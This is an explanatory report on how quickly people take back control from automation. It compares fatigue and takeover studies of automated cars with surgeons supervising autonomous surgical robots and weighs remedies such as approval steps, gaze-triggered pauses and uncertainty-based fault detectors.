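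The 2023 experiment in *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* found a problem that persisted after drivers took back control. Its 180 drivers, mostly students, spent 40 minutes driving by hand, steering while the car controlled its speed, or sitting in a fully automated car. In both automated conditions, they had to watch for a "failure" symbol, which appeared about every ten minutes, and respond by pressing the turn signal. Everyone then drove by hand for five minutes. After two minutes, a van pulled out from the roadside in front of them.

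Three of the 60 people who had driven by hand failed to brake, compared with 10 of 60 after partial automation and 13 of 60 after full automation. Those who braked also reacted more slowly after either kind of automation. The comparison of braking times may understate the problem because it leaves out the 26 people who never braked, most of whom came from the automated groups, though some of them may have swerved instead. Of the 180 drivers, 118 hit the van, and the collision rate was similar after all three kinds of drive, which suggests that the situation was too difficult for a slightly faster reaction to help much.

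Drivers in all three groups became much more tired, but those who had used automation did not report more tiredness, confusion or desire to rest than those who had driven manually. Their muscles were less tired after full automation. Drivers who felt more confused even tended to brake sooner. Asking these drivers how they felt would not have identified the ones about to react slowly.

The lack of a difference seems to contradict the Braunschweig ratings, in which automation clearly made people more tired. Timing is one likely reason. The paper on the 180 drivers suggests that fatigue builds up faster in an automated car but levels off at about the same point as in manual driving. Its participants filled in questionnaires only before and after a 45-minute drive, and by the end the manual drivers could have caught up. The Braunschweig assessors rated visible signs such as drooping eyelids every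 five minutes instead of asking people how tired they felt. Their participants also had even less to keep them awake, because they had no failure symbol to watch for.

### Fatigue, side tasks and being out of the loop

A takeover after a long automated drive can be slow for reasons other than fatigue. A driver who has been reading on a phone may have to put it down and look up. Even a wide-awake driver with nothing else to do may be out of the control loop, meaning they have stopped steering and lost track of the car's speed and surrounding traffic. Many experiments change two or three of these factors at once.

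The effect of side tasks is the easiest to isolate because researchers can compare people with and without a task after the same drive. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to a takeover, while a task that occupied only the eyes, such as one on a fixed screen, added 0.29 seconds. Much of the delay from a phone or tablet therefore seems to come from having to free the hands.

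Side tasks can also keep people awake, which helps explain the conflicting advice about them. In Pan and colleagues' review, side tasks reduced drowsiness but made takeovers worse, with drivers braking later and coming closer to crashing. In the 50-minute experiment by Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler, drivers took over better after an interesting quiz than after a dull task. Both groups had a touchscreen to put aside, so the experiment did not show that a quiz is better than watching the road. Pan and colleagues found that having to monitor the road improved takeovers.

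Reducing drivers' fatigue does not always improve their takeovers. *How to Counteract Driver Fatigue during Conditional Automated Driving* (Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Miller and others in which people who read or watched a video were less fatigued than those who monitored the car, but reacted no faster and kept no greater distance. In another experiment, by Feldhütter, playing Tetris reduced fatigue without improving takeovers. Having to switch tasks may have hindered drivers as much as being more awake helped them. The takeovers may also have been too easy to reveal a difference.

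The 180-driver experiment avoided part of this problem because its side tasks ended before the takeover. Some participants answered trivia questions or talked on the phone during two ten-minute periods of the drive, the second ending as manual driving began. They felt less tired than those without a side task but braked no sooner for the van. In an earlier experiment by the same group, texting or talking during the automated drive did prevent the delay, so the result seems to depend on details such as the type and timing of the task.

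Researchers can separate the effects of fatigue from those of being out of the loop by varying the length of the drive. A driver is out of the loop after either five minutes or an hour of automation, but passive fatigue should be worse after an hour. Weinbeer and colleagues cite a simulator study that compared 5 minutes with 20 and found no difference in takeovers. But by the Braunschweig ratings, rested people are only slightly tired after 20 minutes, so the comparison is not a strong test of fatigue.

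The timing of the hazard also affects how well an experiment isolates fatigue. The vehicle in the Braunschweig experiment braked five seconds after the request, when drivers were still regaining control, so any delay could have come from fatigue, being out of the loop or both. A van that appears after two minutes of manual driving is a better test of fatigue, because drivers normally settle within about ten seconds. The slow braking in the 180-driver experiment therefore suggests that automation had a lasting effect on alertness, as does the slow braking in Saxby and colleagues' experiments.

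But drivers with partial automation were also slower to brake, even though they had been steering the whole time. The automation controlled only their speed, and they had not needed the brake pedal for 40 minutes. Some of the delay could come from losing the habit of braking, which two minutes on an open road may not restore. If so, people might be slow to use whichever control they have not needed, even when other work has kept them fairly alert.

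Testing each person only once adds further uncertainty. Studies of long drives often give each person one takeover, because a second would no longer be a surprise, and compare separate groups. People differ so much in how quickly they tire that small groups may show no difference even if fatigue slows some drivers badly. Weinbeer and colleagues recommend triggering the takeover request when a driver reaches a certain level of drowsiness instead of after a fixed time. That makes the fatigued group more uniform, but it excludes drivers who never reach that level, so the results apply only to people who tire easily.

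Averages can also hide the most dangerous cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme delays, such as those of a driver who is asleep, and that the usual averages leave out people who never respond. If one driver in a hundred slept through the request, a group of 15 would have only about a 14% chance of including such a driver. The reassuring results from these experiments are evidence about the typical tired driver, but they cannot rule out rare failures to respond.

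## Taking back control during an operation

Most drivers in takeover experiments heard an alarm before they took over. A surgeon supervising a robot may have to start the takeover without one, for example when the robot's needle drifts towards a blood vessel. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists emergency hand-overs among the most serious concerns about autonomous surgery, but reports that researchers rarely test them. Estimates of how long a surgeon would need to take over therefore have to come from reasoning and from studies of an industrial robot and of people driving simulated cars.

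### Time to stop the robot

A surgical takeover has five steps. The surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to decide what to do, stop the robot, return hands and eyes to the controls, and correct the problem. The time available runs from the first visible deviation to the injury. If stopping the robot is enough to prevent the injury, the surgeon only has to complete the first three steps in that time.

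In an invented example, a needle moves at 2 mm per second towards a vessel 8 mm away, so the surgeon has 4 seconds.

| | Alert surgeon | Surgeon who is slow to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the drift | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Decide to stop | 1 second | 1 second |
| Press the stop control | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Total | 2.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Result | Needle stops 3 mm short of the vessel | Needle reaches the vessel half a second before the stop |

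Halving the robot's speed near vessels would double the time budget to 8 seconds, and the slower surgeon would stop the needle with 3.5 mm to spare, provided the slower drift was no harder to see.

A surgeon who takes back control quickly enough on average can still sometimes be too late. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on driving and found that takeover times are usually skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the average. Suppose a surgeon notices the drift after 1 second nine times out of ten, but takes 5 seconds the tenth time. The average total is 2.9 seconds, well within the time available, but the needle still reaches the vessel one time in ten.

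Engineers who design Level 3 cars can add a margin for slow drivers by issuing the takeover request earlier. Liang and colleagues calculated from researchers' recommended time budgets an average margin of 6 seconds beyond the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The alert surgeon in the example has a margin of only 1.5 seconds. A surgeon who just needs to halt the robot may need less margin than a driver who has to steer round an obstacle. But nobody chooses the margin in a silent failure, because it depends on how fast the robot is moving and how close it is to something fragile.

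Some faults also have few visible signs. A robot that clips the wrong tube may move smoothly and accurately the whole way, so the only sign of trouble is where it is heading. A surgeon who has lost track of which tube is which may see nothing wrong until the clip closes.

The surgeon also has to work out whether a deviation is a fault. This could take longer than the one second in the example if the robot changes its plan to suit the tissue.

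Anticipation can save some of this time. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes human-initiated takeovers as a heavy burden because the supervisor has to watch continuously and predict accurately what the robot will do next. A surgeon who can do this may reach for the stop control before the needle visibly strays, while one who only watches the needle has to wait for the deviation.

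If the robot requested a takeover, the surgeon would not have to notice the fault, but the request could come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that two real cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane. In the needle example, half a second is just long enough to press the stop control, but not to decide whether to press it.

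### When stopping is not enough

A surgeon can often halt a robot and take time to think, whereas stopping a car dead on a motorway creates a new danger. Operations already include many pauses. The two pig operations in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* had a combined total of five pauses of more than three minutes and 11 of less than a minute, and the team considered these a normal part of the workflow. Wong and Crowe describe a surgeon's pause to think as a safety precaution, even though it interrupts the operation.

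People usually choose a safe moment for such pauses, but a surgeon has to stop a faulty robot whenever the fault occurs. If a vessel is bleeding, it keeps bleeding after the robot halts. If a gripper is holding bowel taut, a frozen arm keeps pulling, and the patient's breathing may move the tissue against it. Letting the arm go slack would relieve the tension, but could release a vessel that a gripper was pinching shut. A stop button that always does the same thing is therefore unlikely to be safe in every phase of an operation.

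In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) compared rigid and yielding control of an industrial robot arm by having it push a socket onto a misaligned bolt 40 times. With rigid control, the peak force averaged 163 newtons, and the safety stop triggered in all 20 trials and needed a manual reset. When the controller let the arm yield, the peak force averaged 50 newtons and the safety stop never triggered. Both forces are far too high for delicate tissue, but a surgical arm that yields should also do less damage while the surgeon works out what has happened. A surgeon facing a bleed may not have time for a manual reset.

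If harm continues after the robot stops, all five steps of the takeover count against the time budget. The operator of the bolting robot needed 3 to 10 seconds after stopping it to take control by hand. With the same delay, the alert surgeon in the example would stop the robot 2.5 seconds after the deviation but could not begin a correction until 5.5 to 12.5 seconds after it. The extra time hardly matters if the needle has stopped short of a vessel, but if it has torn the vessel, blood may cover the tear before the surgeon can grasp it.

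Sometimes the surgeon has to abandon the robot and continue with hand-held instruments or through a larger incision. Before the humanoid robot operations, the team listed three reasons to do this: unstable circulation, too poor a view or too little space to continue safely, and a technical limit of the robot. None of these arose in either operation. Agreeing on such criteria beforehand saves a surgeon from settling them in an emergency, but somebody still has to withdraw the instruments and move the robot's arms out of the way. The surgeon at a console is usually not wearing sterile gloves and a gown, so the bedside assistant may have to put pressure on a bleeding vessel first.

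### Getting hands back on the controls

According to *The Dry Lab*, a Henry Ford Health training sheet for junior surgeons, the da Vinci console has an emergency stop beside the power button, on the panel to the surgeon's right. That position suits a surgeon who seldom needs the stop and whose hands are normally busy with the instruments. A surgeon supervising an autonomous phase would need a stop control they could reach without looking for it.

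The surgeon moves each instrument with a grip held between finger and thumb. Before the surgeon resumes manual control, the grip has to point the same way as the instrument on the screen. Otherwise, the instrument would turn in the right direction but point in a different direction from the surgeon's hand.

Researchers can program da Vinci arms with a set of open-source hardware and software called the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), which imitates how the clinical system hands over control. According to dVRK's *PSM teleoperation*, the sequence is:

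1. Motors turn the grip to match the instrument's orientation, by default to within 5 degrees.
2. The surgeon wiggles the grip slightly to show that their fingers are on it.
3. The surgeon's movements begin to drive the instrument.
4. The instrument's jaws open or close gradually until they match the surgeon's fingers.

The clinical system also has a sensor for the surgeon's head, and allows control only if the surgeon is looking into the viewer. After an instrument change, icons on its screen prompt the surgeon to open, close or rotate the grips until they match.

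The last step in the list could be dangerous after an autonomous phase. If the robot is clamping a vessel and the surgeon takes over with open fingers, the jaws will start to open. They move gradually, so the surgeon has time to squeeze, but only a surgeon who knows what the jaws are holding will realise they need to.

Haste can also delay the takeover. *Ratcheting for Master Alignment of a Teleoperated Minimally Invasive Surgical Instrument* (Itkowitz, DiMaio and colleagues, 2016), a patent application from the da Vinci's manufacturer, describes a system whose motors align the grip. If the surgeon overpowers the motors during alignment, the system displays a warning and tries again, which often slows the surgeon down. The surgeon also can't see the grips while looking at the operation. A surgeon startled by a sudden fault might well seize the grips too firmly and cause this delay.

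Itkowitz and colleagues had reason to emphasise the delay, because their patent application was meant to protect a way of avoiding it, and they gave no timings. Their invention lets the surgeon start moving at once and reduces the misalignment as the hand moves. Engineers might also keep the grips aligned throughout an autonomous phase, so that the surgeon could use them at any time.

The figure of 3 to 10 seconds is only a rough guide to surgery. It comes from 20 trials by one experienced operator, who had to line up a hand-held stylus with the robot's tool. Pagliara and colleagues expect that automatic alignment would make this faster, and the da Vinci already has motors for it. But their operator knew that every trial would involve a takeover. A surgeon caught by surprise after watching the robot stitch well for an hour would probably take longer.

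The operator tightened the bolt in 19 of the 20 trials. In the other trial, the robot's arm collided with itself without the operator realising, although a screen showed the position of the whole arm. A surgeon rushing to control a bleeding vessel could likewise concentrate on the instrument tips and miss a collision further back.

Correcting a problem may take much longer than regaining control. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of people tightening bolts by remote control inside the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor. Each problem, usually a small misalignment, caused a delay of between 12 seconds and more than 10 minutes. Surgeons may make familiar repairs faster, but measuring only the time until they take the controls would leave out most of the work.

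### Driving simulations at a da Vinci console

Two experiments in Budapest measured takeovers at a da Vinci console, but the participants were driving a simulated car. The researchers fixed pieces of a steering wheel to the console's hand controls and adapted its foot pedals as an accelerator and brake. The road appeared in three dimensions in the console's viewer, and participants could see it only when they put their heads into the viewer.

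In 2020, Nagy, Drexler and colleagues ran a pilot with seven people, described in *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*. After a minute of practice, each person went through eight scenarios. The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant sat with their head outside the viewer and typed a text message. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, and the car immediately switched to manual control. By the time participants looked into the viewer, the car was already drifting out of its lane.

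The pedestrian stepped into the road in half the scenarios and stayed on the pavement in the rest, where the alarm was false. The researchers also varied the weather and whether a car was coming the other way. They timed each takeover from the alarm to the first large steering movement or press of the brake. Takeover times seemed to fall slightly with practice, but seven people are too few to be confident of that. The two participants with the slowest average times rated their own performance highly.

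*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 15 licensed drivers, mostly aged 21 to 34. The researchers dropped the rain, which had made no significant difference, and kept four scenarios. After each one, they scored participants' situation awareness from their answers to questions about events and surroundings, such as the cause of the emergency, the speed limit and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers.

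| | Runs with a collision | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.82 seconds | 2.70 seconds |
| Average situation awareness score | 2.79 | 3.87 |

Neither difference was statistically significant across all the runs. But in the third and fourth scenarios, analyzed separately, people with higher awareness scores had significantly fewer collisions (correlations of −0.60 and −0.55). Awareness improved slightly with each scenario, while takeover times did not reliably change. Levendovics and colleagues concluded that understanding the situation matters more than reacting quickly.

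That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Everyone went through the scenarios in the same order, so practice could have improved both their driving and their answers. The questions came after the emergency, and a crash may have disturbed people's memory of what happened before it. Remembering the colour of a person's trousers is also a poor measure of whether a driver knew how to avoid that person.

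The time budget was probably too short for faster reactions to make much difference. On average, participants made their first movement only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds before the car reached the pedestrian. Most collisions were with the kerb, which suggests that many people struggled to control a car that was already drifting. A surgical robot that held still during the hand-over would spare the surgeon that problem.

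The experiments give a rough idea of how long someone takes to put down a phone, look into a da Vinci viewer and make a first movement, but not of how long a surgeon would need to resume suturing. The participants never had to match a grip to an instrument, and a first turn of the wheel requires much less precision than catching a needle. The automated drives were also too short to cause passive fatigue, and no comparison group watched the road throughout, as a supervising surgeon would watch the operation. Levendovics and colleagues propose adding such a group.

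### Awareness of the room

A supervising surgeon who keeps their head in the viewer avoids the delay of returning to it. The enclosed view may also help them concentrate. In *Problem Solver*, an article by the da Vinci's manufacturer, Intuitive, a surgeon compares working at the console to an athlete's "flow state". On the newest model, the surgeon can adjust settings such as the gas pressure that inflates the abdomen without looking up from the viewer. However, Intuitive sells the console and is describing active operating. A surgeon with nothing to do might find the same view monotonous.

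The viewer also hides much of the room. Wong and Crowe report that console surgeons cannot clearly see the patient, the team or the outside of the robot, and that the robot's arms often collide with each other, the patient or the assistant. A supervising surgeon might watch every stitch and still not notice an arm pressing on the patient's leg. Coloured lights on the arms show when the robot needs attention or has a fault, but the surgeon cannot easily see them from the console.

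The surgeon therefore depends on other people to notice some faults. Those people may not speak up, because the assistant is often the least experienced member of the team. Surgeons and assistants can communicate partly through the image they share, but the surgeon can see little of what the scrub nurse is doing. The most common communication problem in robotic surgery is having to repeat a request because the bedside staff could not hear it or did not know who it was for.

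A takeover makes this harder because nobody has planned for it. Wong and Crowe cite a study in which requests the team had anticipated took a fifth as long as unanticipated ones. After a silent failure, the surgeon's first request for suction or a clamp is likely to be unexpected. An alert bedside team, which a driver alone in a car doesn't have, could still save time by preparing instruments while the surgeon regains control.

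Everyone also has to know who is controlling the robot. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, most drivers thought they were handling the takeover themselves even though the automation had intervened. If a robot kept correcting its position during a surgical takeover, the surgeon might misjudge how the instrument was responding to their hand. The assistant might also reach in to change a tool, thinking the robot had stopped.

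### Which driving results apply to surgery

Hospitals have little experience of passing control between surgeon and robot during an operation. Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* that robots that leave every decision to the surgeon, or need very little human input, are easier to engineer than those in between. Driving research can help, but some of its results apply to surgery much better than others.

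| Result from driving | Does it apply to surgery? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tired people often respond quickly to a loud takeover request | Only if the robot detects the fault | In a silent failure, the surgeon has to notice it unaided |
| Drivers take two to three seconds on average | Not as a number | The time depends on the controls, the warning and the task |
| A few people respond very late or not at all | Yes | Surgeons can have lapses of attention too |
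| Steering and speed are unsteady for several seconds after a takeover | Probably, and it may matter more | The surgeon's first movement may have to be accurate to a millimetre |
| Drivers brake late after a long time without using the pedal | Possibly | A supervising surgeon may go weeks without using the stop control |
| Holding a phone delays a takeover | Partly | The surgeon's hands are usually empty but may be away from the grips |

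Surgical takeovers are likely to be harder than driving takeovers because they require more precision. A driver can often start with a rough response, such as braking, and refine it afterwards. A surgeon who takes over with a needle halfway through a vessel wall may do harm with the first careless movement. Halting the robot gives the surgeon time to settle, so this difference matters most when a halt is unsafe.

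A surgeon's expertise should help most with understanding and correcting the fault. Driving experience made no detectable difference to awareness, takeover times or collisions among the 15 people at the da Vinci console, but they were mostly young and had all been looking at a phone. An experienced surgeon who has been following the operation would know far more about what was likely to go wrong. That advantage could shrink over the years, because surgeons who leave most of their suturing to robots may lose some of the skill they need when a robot fails.

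Fatigue could affect each step differently. The driving studies give most reason to worry about noticing, because tired drivers generally coped after an alarm but were slower to brake for hazards that came without one. A surgical experiment that began with an alarm would miss this problem. Researchers would have to start timing when the fault first becomes visible and record when the surgeon looks at it, stops the robot, regains control and completes the repair. They would also need to include faults that continue to do harm after the robot stops, because supervision would look safer than it is if stopping always solved the problem.

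## Ways to keep a supervising surgeon ready

A supervising surgeon has to stay alert, notice a fault, understand it and act on it, and a remedy that helps with one of these steps may not help with the others. For example, a spoken reminder could wake a drowsy surgeon without making a badly placed stitch easier to see. The remedies below come mostly from driving, robot engineering and ordinary robotic surgery. Nobody appears to have tried any of them with surgeons supervising a long autonomous phase, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on how each remedy would work.

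| Remedy | Staying alert | Noticing | Understanding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each stitch or step | Some help | Main benefit | Some help | Little help |
| Sewing some stitches by hand | Main benefit | Little help | Some help | Some help |
| Spoken questions and updates | Main benefit | Some help | Some help | Little help |
| Pausing when the surgeon looks away | Some help | Main benefit | Little help | Little help |
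| Handing back control when uncertain | Little help | Main benefit | Little help | Little help |
| Practising with deliberate failures | Little help | Some help | Main benefit | Main benefit |
| Planned review pauses | Some help | Little help | Main benefit | Little help |
| A second person watching | Some help | Main benefit | Some help | Some help |

Four of the remedies mainly help with noticing, and only practice does much for acting.

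### Approving each stitch

According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, the bowel-sewing robot STAR needs a human to approve its plan and then works independently. A robot could instead stop before every stitch, show on the screen where the needle will enter and leave the tissue, and wait for the surgeon to press a button. This would make inattention safer, because the robot would not place the next stitch if the surgeon did nothing.

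The surgeon is probably more likely to look before pressing the button if there is often something to correct. In tests on live animals, STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. A surgeon checking that robot would find a problem with about one stitch in three. With one faulty stitch in 200, as in the earlier invented example, the surgeon would approve 199 good stitches for every faulty one, and pressing the button could easily become a reflex. Requiring a decision also does not ensure that it is made carefully, since the surgeons in Morais's experiment had to judge each cutting line separately and still accepted most of the incorrect ones.

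The surgeon also gives approval too early to catch a needle that slips halfway through a stitch. At five seconds each, 40 approvals would add more than three minutes to an autonomous phase.

Surgeons might check each step more carefully if they had fewer to approve. In the gallbladder procedure, the robot could wait for approval only before the first clip and the cut on each tube, for a total of four approvals across 17 tasks. The system could also require the surgeon to point to the correct tube before the screen shows which one the robot has chosen. Pointing would take longer than pressing a button, but it would be hard to do without looking.

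### Sewing some stitches by hand

The surgeon could take over at intervals, for example by sewing two stitches after every ten the robot places. This would break up the monitoring, keep the surgeon in practice and show them how well the tissue is holding.

Driving research gives only mixed support for keeping surgeons alert by giving them short turns at operating manually. In the van experiments, people who had watched automation were still slow to brake after two minutes of manual driving, so a stitch or two might not be enough to undo passive fatigue. *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, by Mahajan, Large and colleagues, summarises an experiment by Neubauer and others in which letting drivers choose when to use the automation did not make them more alert. If surgeons are similar, a fixed schedule may work better than letting them decide when they need a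 turn, though the experiment did not test a schedule.

In the other experiment, by Merat and others, drivers' gaze and lane position took 10 to 15 seconds to settle after the automation handed back control, and their steering took 35 to 40 seconds. A surgeon might be least steady during the first stitch of each turn. Keeping the surgeon alert this way would then put the patient at some risk, especially if the robot sews more evenly than the surgeon does. The surgeon could take their turns on the least delicate part of the wound, or do a smaller job such as trimming the thread.

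Every exchange of control requires matching the grips and keeping the jaws closed. A planned exchange is much safer than an emergency takeover because the robot can first put the needle somewhere harmless. Planned exchanges would also let the surgeon practice many times before having to take over in a hurry.

### Spoken questions and updates

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether conversation could keep drivers ready. Twenty-four people each took two simulator drives with about 25 minutes of automation, and had a voice assistant on one of them. An experimenter played the assistant's recorded messages, which covered speed limits, the route, the weather and music. The assistant started a new exchange at least every three minutes, and most exchanges lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

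Six drivers nodded off without the assistant and the takeover request startled them, but no drivers nodded off with it. Drivers rated their sleepiness just before the request at an average of 6.83 on a nine-point scale without the assistant and 5.50 with it, although they gave these ratings from memory at the end of the drive. They also looked at the road ahead more often around the takeover when they had the assistant.

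Mahajan and colleagues report that the assistant made a timely takeover 39% more likely. The figure comes from a statistical model in which takeover times with the assistant were 0.61 times as long as those without it, so it is more accurate to say that drivers took 39% less time to take over. A five-second takeover would shorten to about three seconds. The estimate is imprecise, since the model's standard error is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

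Part of the benefit may have come from information rather than alertness. The assistant had told drivers about a pedestrian crossing ahead, although it stayed silent for the last minute before the takeover request. The car also announced the takeover, so the experiment did not test whether conversation helps people notice a failure that comes without warning.

A voice system could ask the surgeon which edge of the wound the needle will enter next, or mention that the robot is about to work close to a vessel. Questions about the operation should draw the surgeon's attention back to the screen, whereas general conversation might only keep them awake. In a 50-minute experiment by Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler, an interesting quiz helped drivers take over from an automated car, but they did not have to watch the road while answering.

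The subject and timing of questions put to the surgeon both matter. Mahajan and colleagues cite an experiment by Saxby and others in which 30-second phone calls about traffic collisions upset drivers and made them drive worse afterwards. A surgeon thinking about an answer could also miss the stitch the robot is making. Software could estimate the surgeon's workload, as the Purdue suction robot did, and time the questions accordingly, but it would have to recognise inattention as well as strain.

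Updates from the robot can also mislead the surgeon. If the robot has mistaken one tube for another, it will announce the wrong name just as it would the right one. Asking the surgeon to name the tube first would keep the robot's mistake from influencing the surgeon's answer.

### Pausing when the surgeon looks away

An autonomous robot could use the da Vinci's head sensor to pause whenever the surgeon leaves the viewer, or an eye tracker to pause when they look away from the instruments.

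The eye-tracking technology needed for a robot to pause when its supervisor looks away exists. *Eye Gaze Tracking in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (Takács and Haidegger, 2024), a review of 28 publications, describes a commercial robot, the Senhance, whose camera follows the surgeon's gaze. Other researchers in the review used eye tracking to measure skill, stress and workload. The review does not describe any robot that pauses this way.

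Such a pause would guarantee that the surgeon was looking at the operation, but they could still be thinking about something else. Takács and Haidegger report that people who fix their gaze for more of a task tend to be more skilled, but that very long fixations may indicate fatigue or confusion. A steady gaze could therefore reflect either skill or inattention. Checking whether the surgeon looks at the next entry point before the needle gets there might be more informative, since they would have to follow the plan to do this.

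Surgeons also have good reasons to look away, such as speaking to the anaesthetist or checking whether a robot arm is pressing on the patient. If the robot stopped every time, they might give up these checks or learn to keep their heads still in the viewer. A pause at the wrong moment could do harm, so the robot could first sound a tone, finish the current movement and then wait at a safe point. The system would also need to be reliable. In one study of the Senhance on piglets, surgeons complained that the gaze-controlled camera moved too fast and lagged when they switched it on.

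### Robots that hand back control when uncertain

If a robot could detect its own problems, the surgeon would not have to notice them unaided. One method is to train several models for the same task and see whether they agree. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, used it in a simulator for one part of suturing, in which the robot pushes a needle into the tissue. The method has four steps:

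1. Several models learn from the same set of about 100 demonstrations, each starting from different settings.
2. As the robot sews, each model takes in the camera image and the arm's position and proposes the next few movements.
3. The robot follows the average of these proposals.
4. Software measures how much the proposals differ. If they differ by more than they did in familiar situations, the robot returns control to the surgeon.

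The models have learned to act similarly in situations that the demonstrations covered. In unfamiliar situations, their outputs tend to diverge because they had no demonstrations to learn from.

Disagreement rose when the team moved the camera to a poor angle and when it shifted the practice tissue after the needle had gone in. When the robot dropped its needle at step 8, the software did not flag a problem until step 30. Empleo and colleagues suspect that the tissue and the robot's arm mostly hid the needle, so the picture hardly changed. After each warning, they let the robot continue instead of handing control to a person. The robot kept trying to correct for the moved camera and tissue, so an immediate handover might sometimes have interrupted a successful recovery.

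The team also designed a safeguard that does not depend on the surgeon. It keeps the needle within an egg-shaped region around the wound so that a bad command cannot tear the needle out of the tissue. So far they have tested the safeguard only on a recorded movement.

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* describes a test of real handovers with a da Vinci research arm that moved pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Five models controlled the arm, and a person finished the task whenever the software requested help. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of 40 trials. With help, it failed in two, because the software did not detect those failures. The software also made four unnecessary requests in the 19 trials that the robot could have completed alone.

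The software cannot detect a mistake that all the models have learned, because they will not disagree. For example, models trained only on gallbladders with ordinary anatomy might all identify the same wrong tube in a patient with unusual anatomy.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared fault detectors on four tasks, two in simulation and two with real da Vinci research arms. They adapted the disagreement method to three models. It caught 19 of 20 dropped needles but none of the 20 needles that slipped. Overall, it caught only 32.2% of the 320 failures. The models can agree on the next movement even when the needle is not moving as planned.

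Their own detector learns from successful runs how the camera picture should change after a set of commands, and sounds an alarm when the real picture does not match. With a camera at the instrument's wrist, it caught 95.6% of failures, an average of 0.98 seconds after they began. In the earlier example of a needle drifting towards a vessel, an alarm that fast would leave about three of the four seconds to stop it. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the detector caught only 46.2% of failures, so its value in an operation may depend heavily on where the camera is. It also checks only short stretches of movement, so it might miss a well-placed clip on the wrong tube.

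### What false alarms cost

The detector with the wrist camera sounded a false alarm in 2.5% of successful runs, and real faults may be much rarer than that. Suppose each stitch is like one test run and one stitch in 200 is faulty. In 1,000 stitches, the detector would catch nearly all of the five faults and raise about 25 false alarms, so about five in every six alarms would be false. When Huang and colleagues trained the detector four times from different starting points, the false alarm rate averaged 4.7%, which would nearly double the number of false alarms.

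The detector would miss a fault about once in 4,500 stitches. Before the first miss, the surgeon would have answered about 135 alarms, most of them false, and would never have had to find a fault unaided. The surgeon could reasonably start to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well.

A more cautious threshold catches more faults at the price of more false alarms. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* proposes choosing the threshold that minimises

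missed faults + (p × needless requests)

where p is the chance that a needless request causes a failure somewhere else by distracting the expert. If p were 1 in 50, for example, 50 needless requests would count as much as one missed fault. The formula leaves out a slower cost, which is that people who hear many false alarms may respond less carefully to the next real one.

A threshold that works for one task may also be wrong for another. On a two-armed task, the same robot requested help in seven of ten trials although it needed help in only one. A second threshold, based on how much the models disagreed about rotation, produced one request, in the trial that needed it. But on the original one-armed task, the rotation threshold had produced twice as many needless requests as the first threshold, so a hospital could not choose one and use it throughout an operation.

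### Practising with failures

*FDA issues draft guidance on assessing physiologic closed-loop control devices* (Eglovitch, 2022) describes the agency's advice on machines that monitor a patient and adjust treatment automatically, such as some ventilators and anaesthesia systems. The FDA noted that people who experience automation failures in training may make fewer errors later, because the failures encourage them to think critically. It also warned that users could become complacent, lose skills and know less about the patient's condition. The draft did not cover surgical robots, but a supervising surgeon faces the same risks.

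Surgeons could practise on a simulated robot that sometimes drops a needle, heads for the wrong tube or hands over control while clamping a vessel. This would teach them what faults look like and how to stop the robot, match the grips and repair the damage. Sessions without failures might build too much trust, as the run of correct suggestions seems to have done in Dratsch's mammogram experiment.

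Experience also affects when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot navigating past obstacles. Novices intervened early and often sent the robot on needless detours. More experienced operators waited until it met an obstacle, and the experts then steered it away from trouble. Good corrections are worth learning, but the habit of waiting could be dangerous near a blood vessel. Surgeons would need to practise with some faults that the robot corrects itself and others that do harm within seconds.

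Practice sessions canneasily reproduce how rare real faults are, so a surgeon who did well in one may still stop watching after three months of faultless operations. Practice is therefore more likely to improve how surgeons take over than to keep them watchful while the system is stitching well. Trainers should also measure performance instead of asking surgeons how they did, since the two slowest participants in the Budapest pilot thought they had done well.

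### Planned pauses to review progress

Surgeons seated comfortably at a console, away from the patient, can lose track of how long an operation has lasted. *The second “time-out”* (Song, Vemana and colleagues, 2013) proposes that the whole team stop three to four hours into a long robotic operation to go through a checklist. The surgeon reviews progress and considers whether to change approach or consult a colleague. The surgical team also assesses its own mental and physical engagement and whether anyone needs a short break. The others check the patient's position, blood loss and equipment.

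A group of surgeons at Washington University in St. Louis tried the checklist voluntarily. They liked it, and it could take as little as a few minutes, but Song and colleagues had not yet shown that it made operations safer. Song and colleagues also found that only about one in five long operations included the repeat dose of antibiotics that helps prevent infection. This suggests that teams forget even routine tasks as the hours pass, which is a good reason to schedule reminders.

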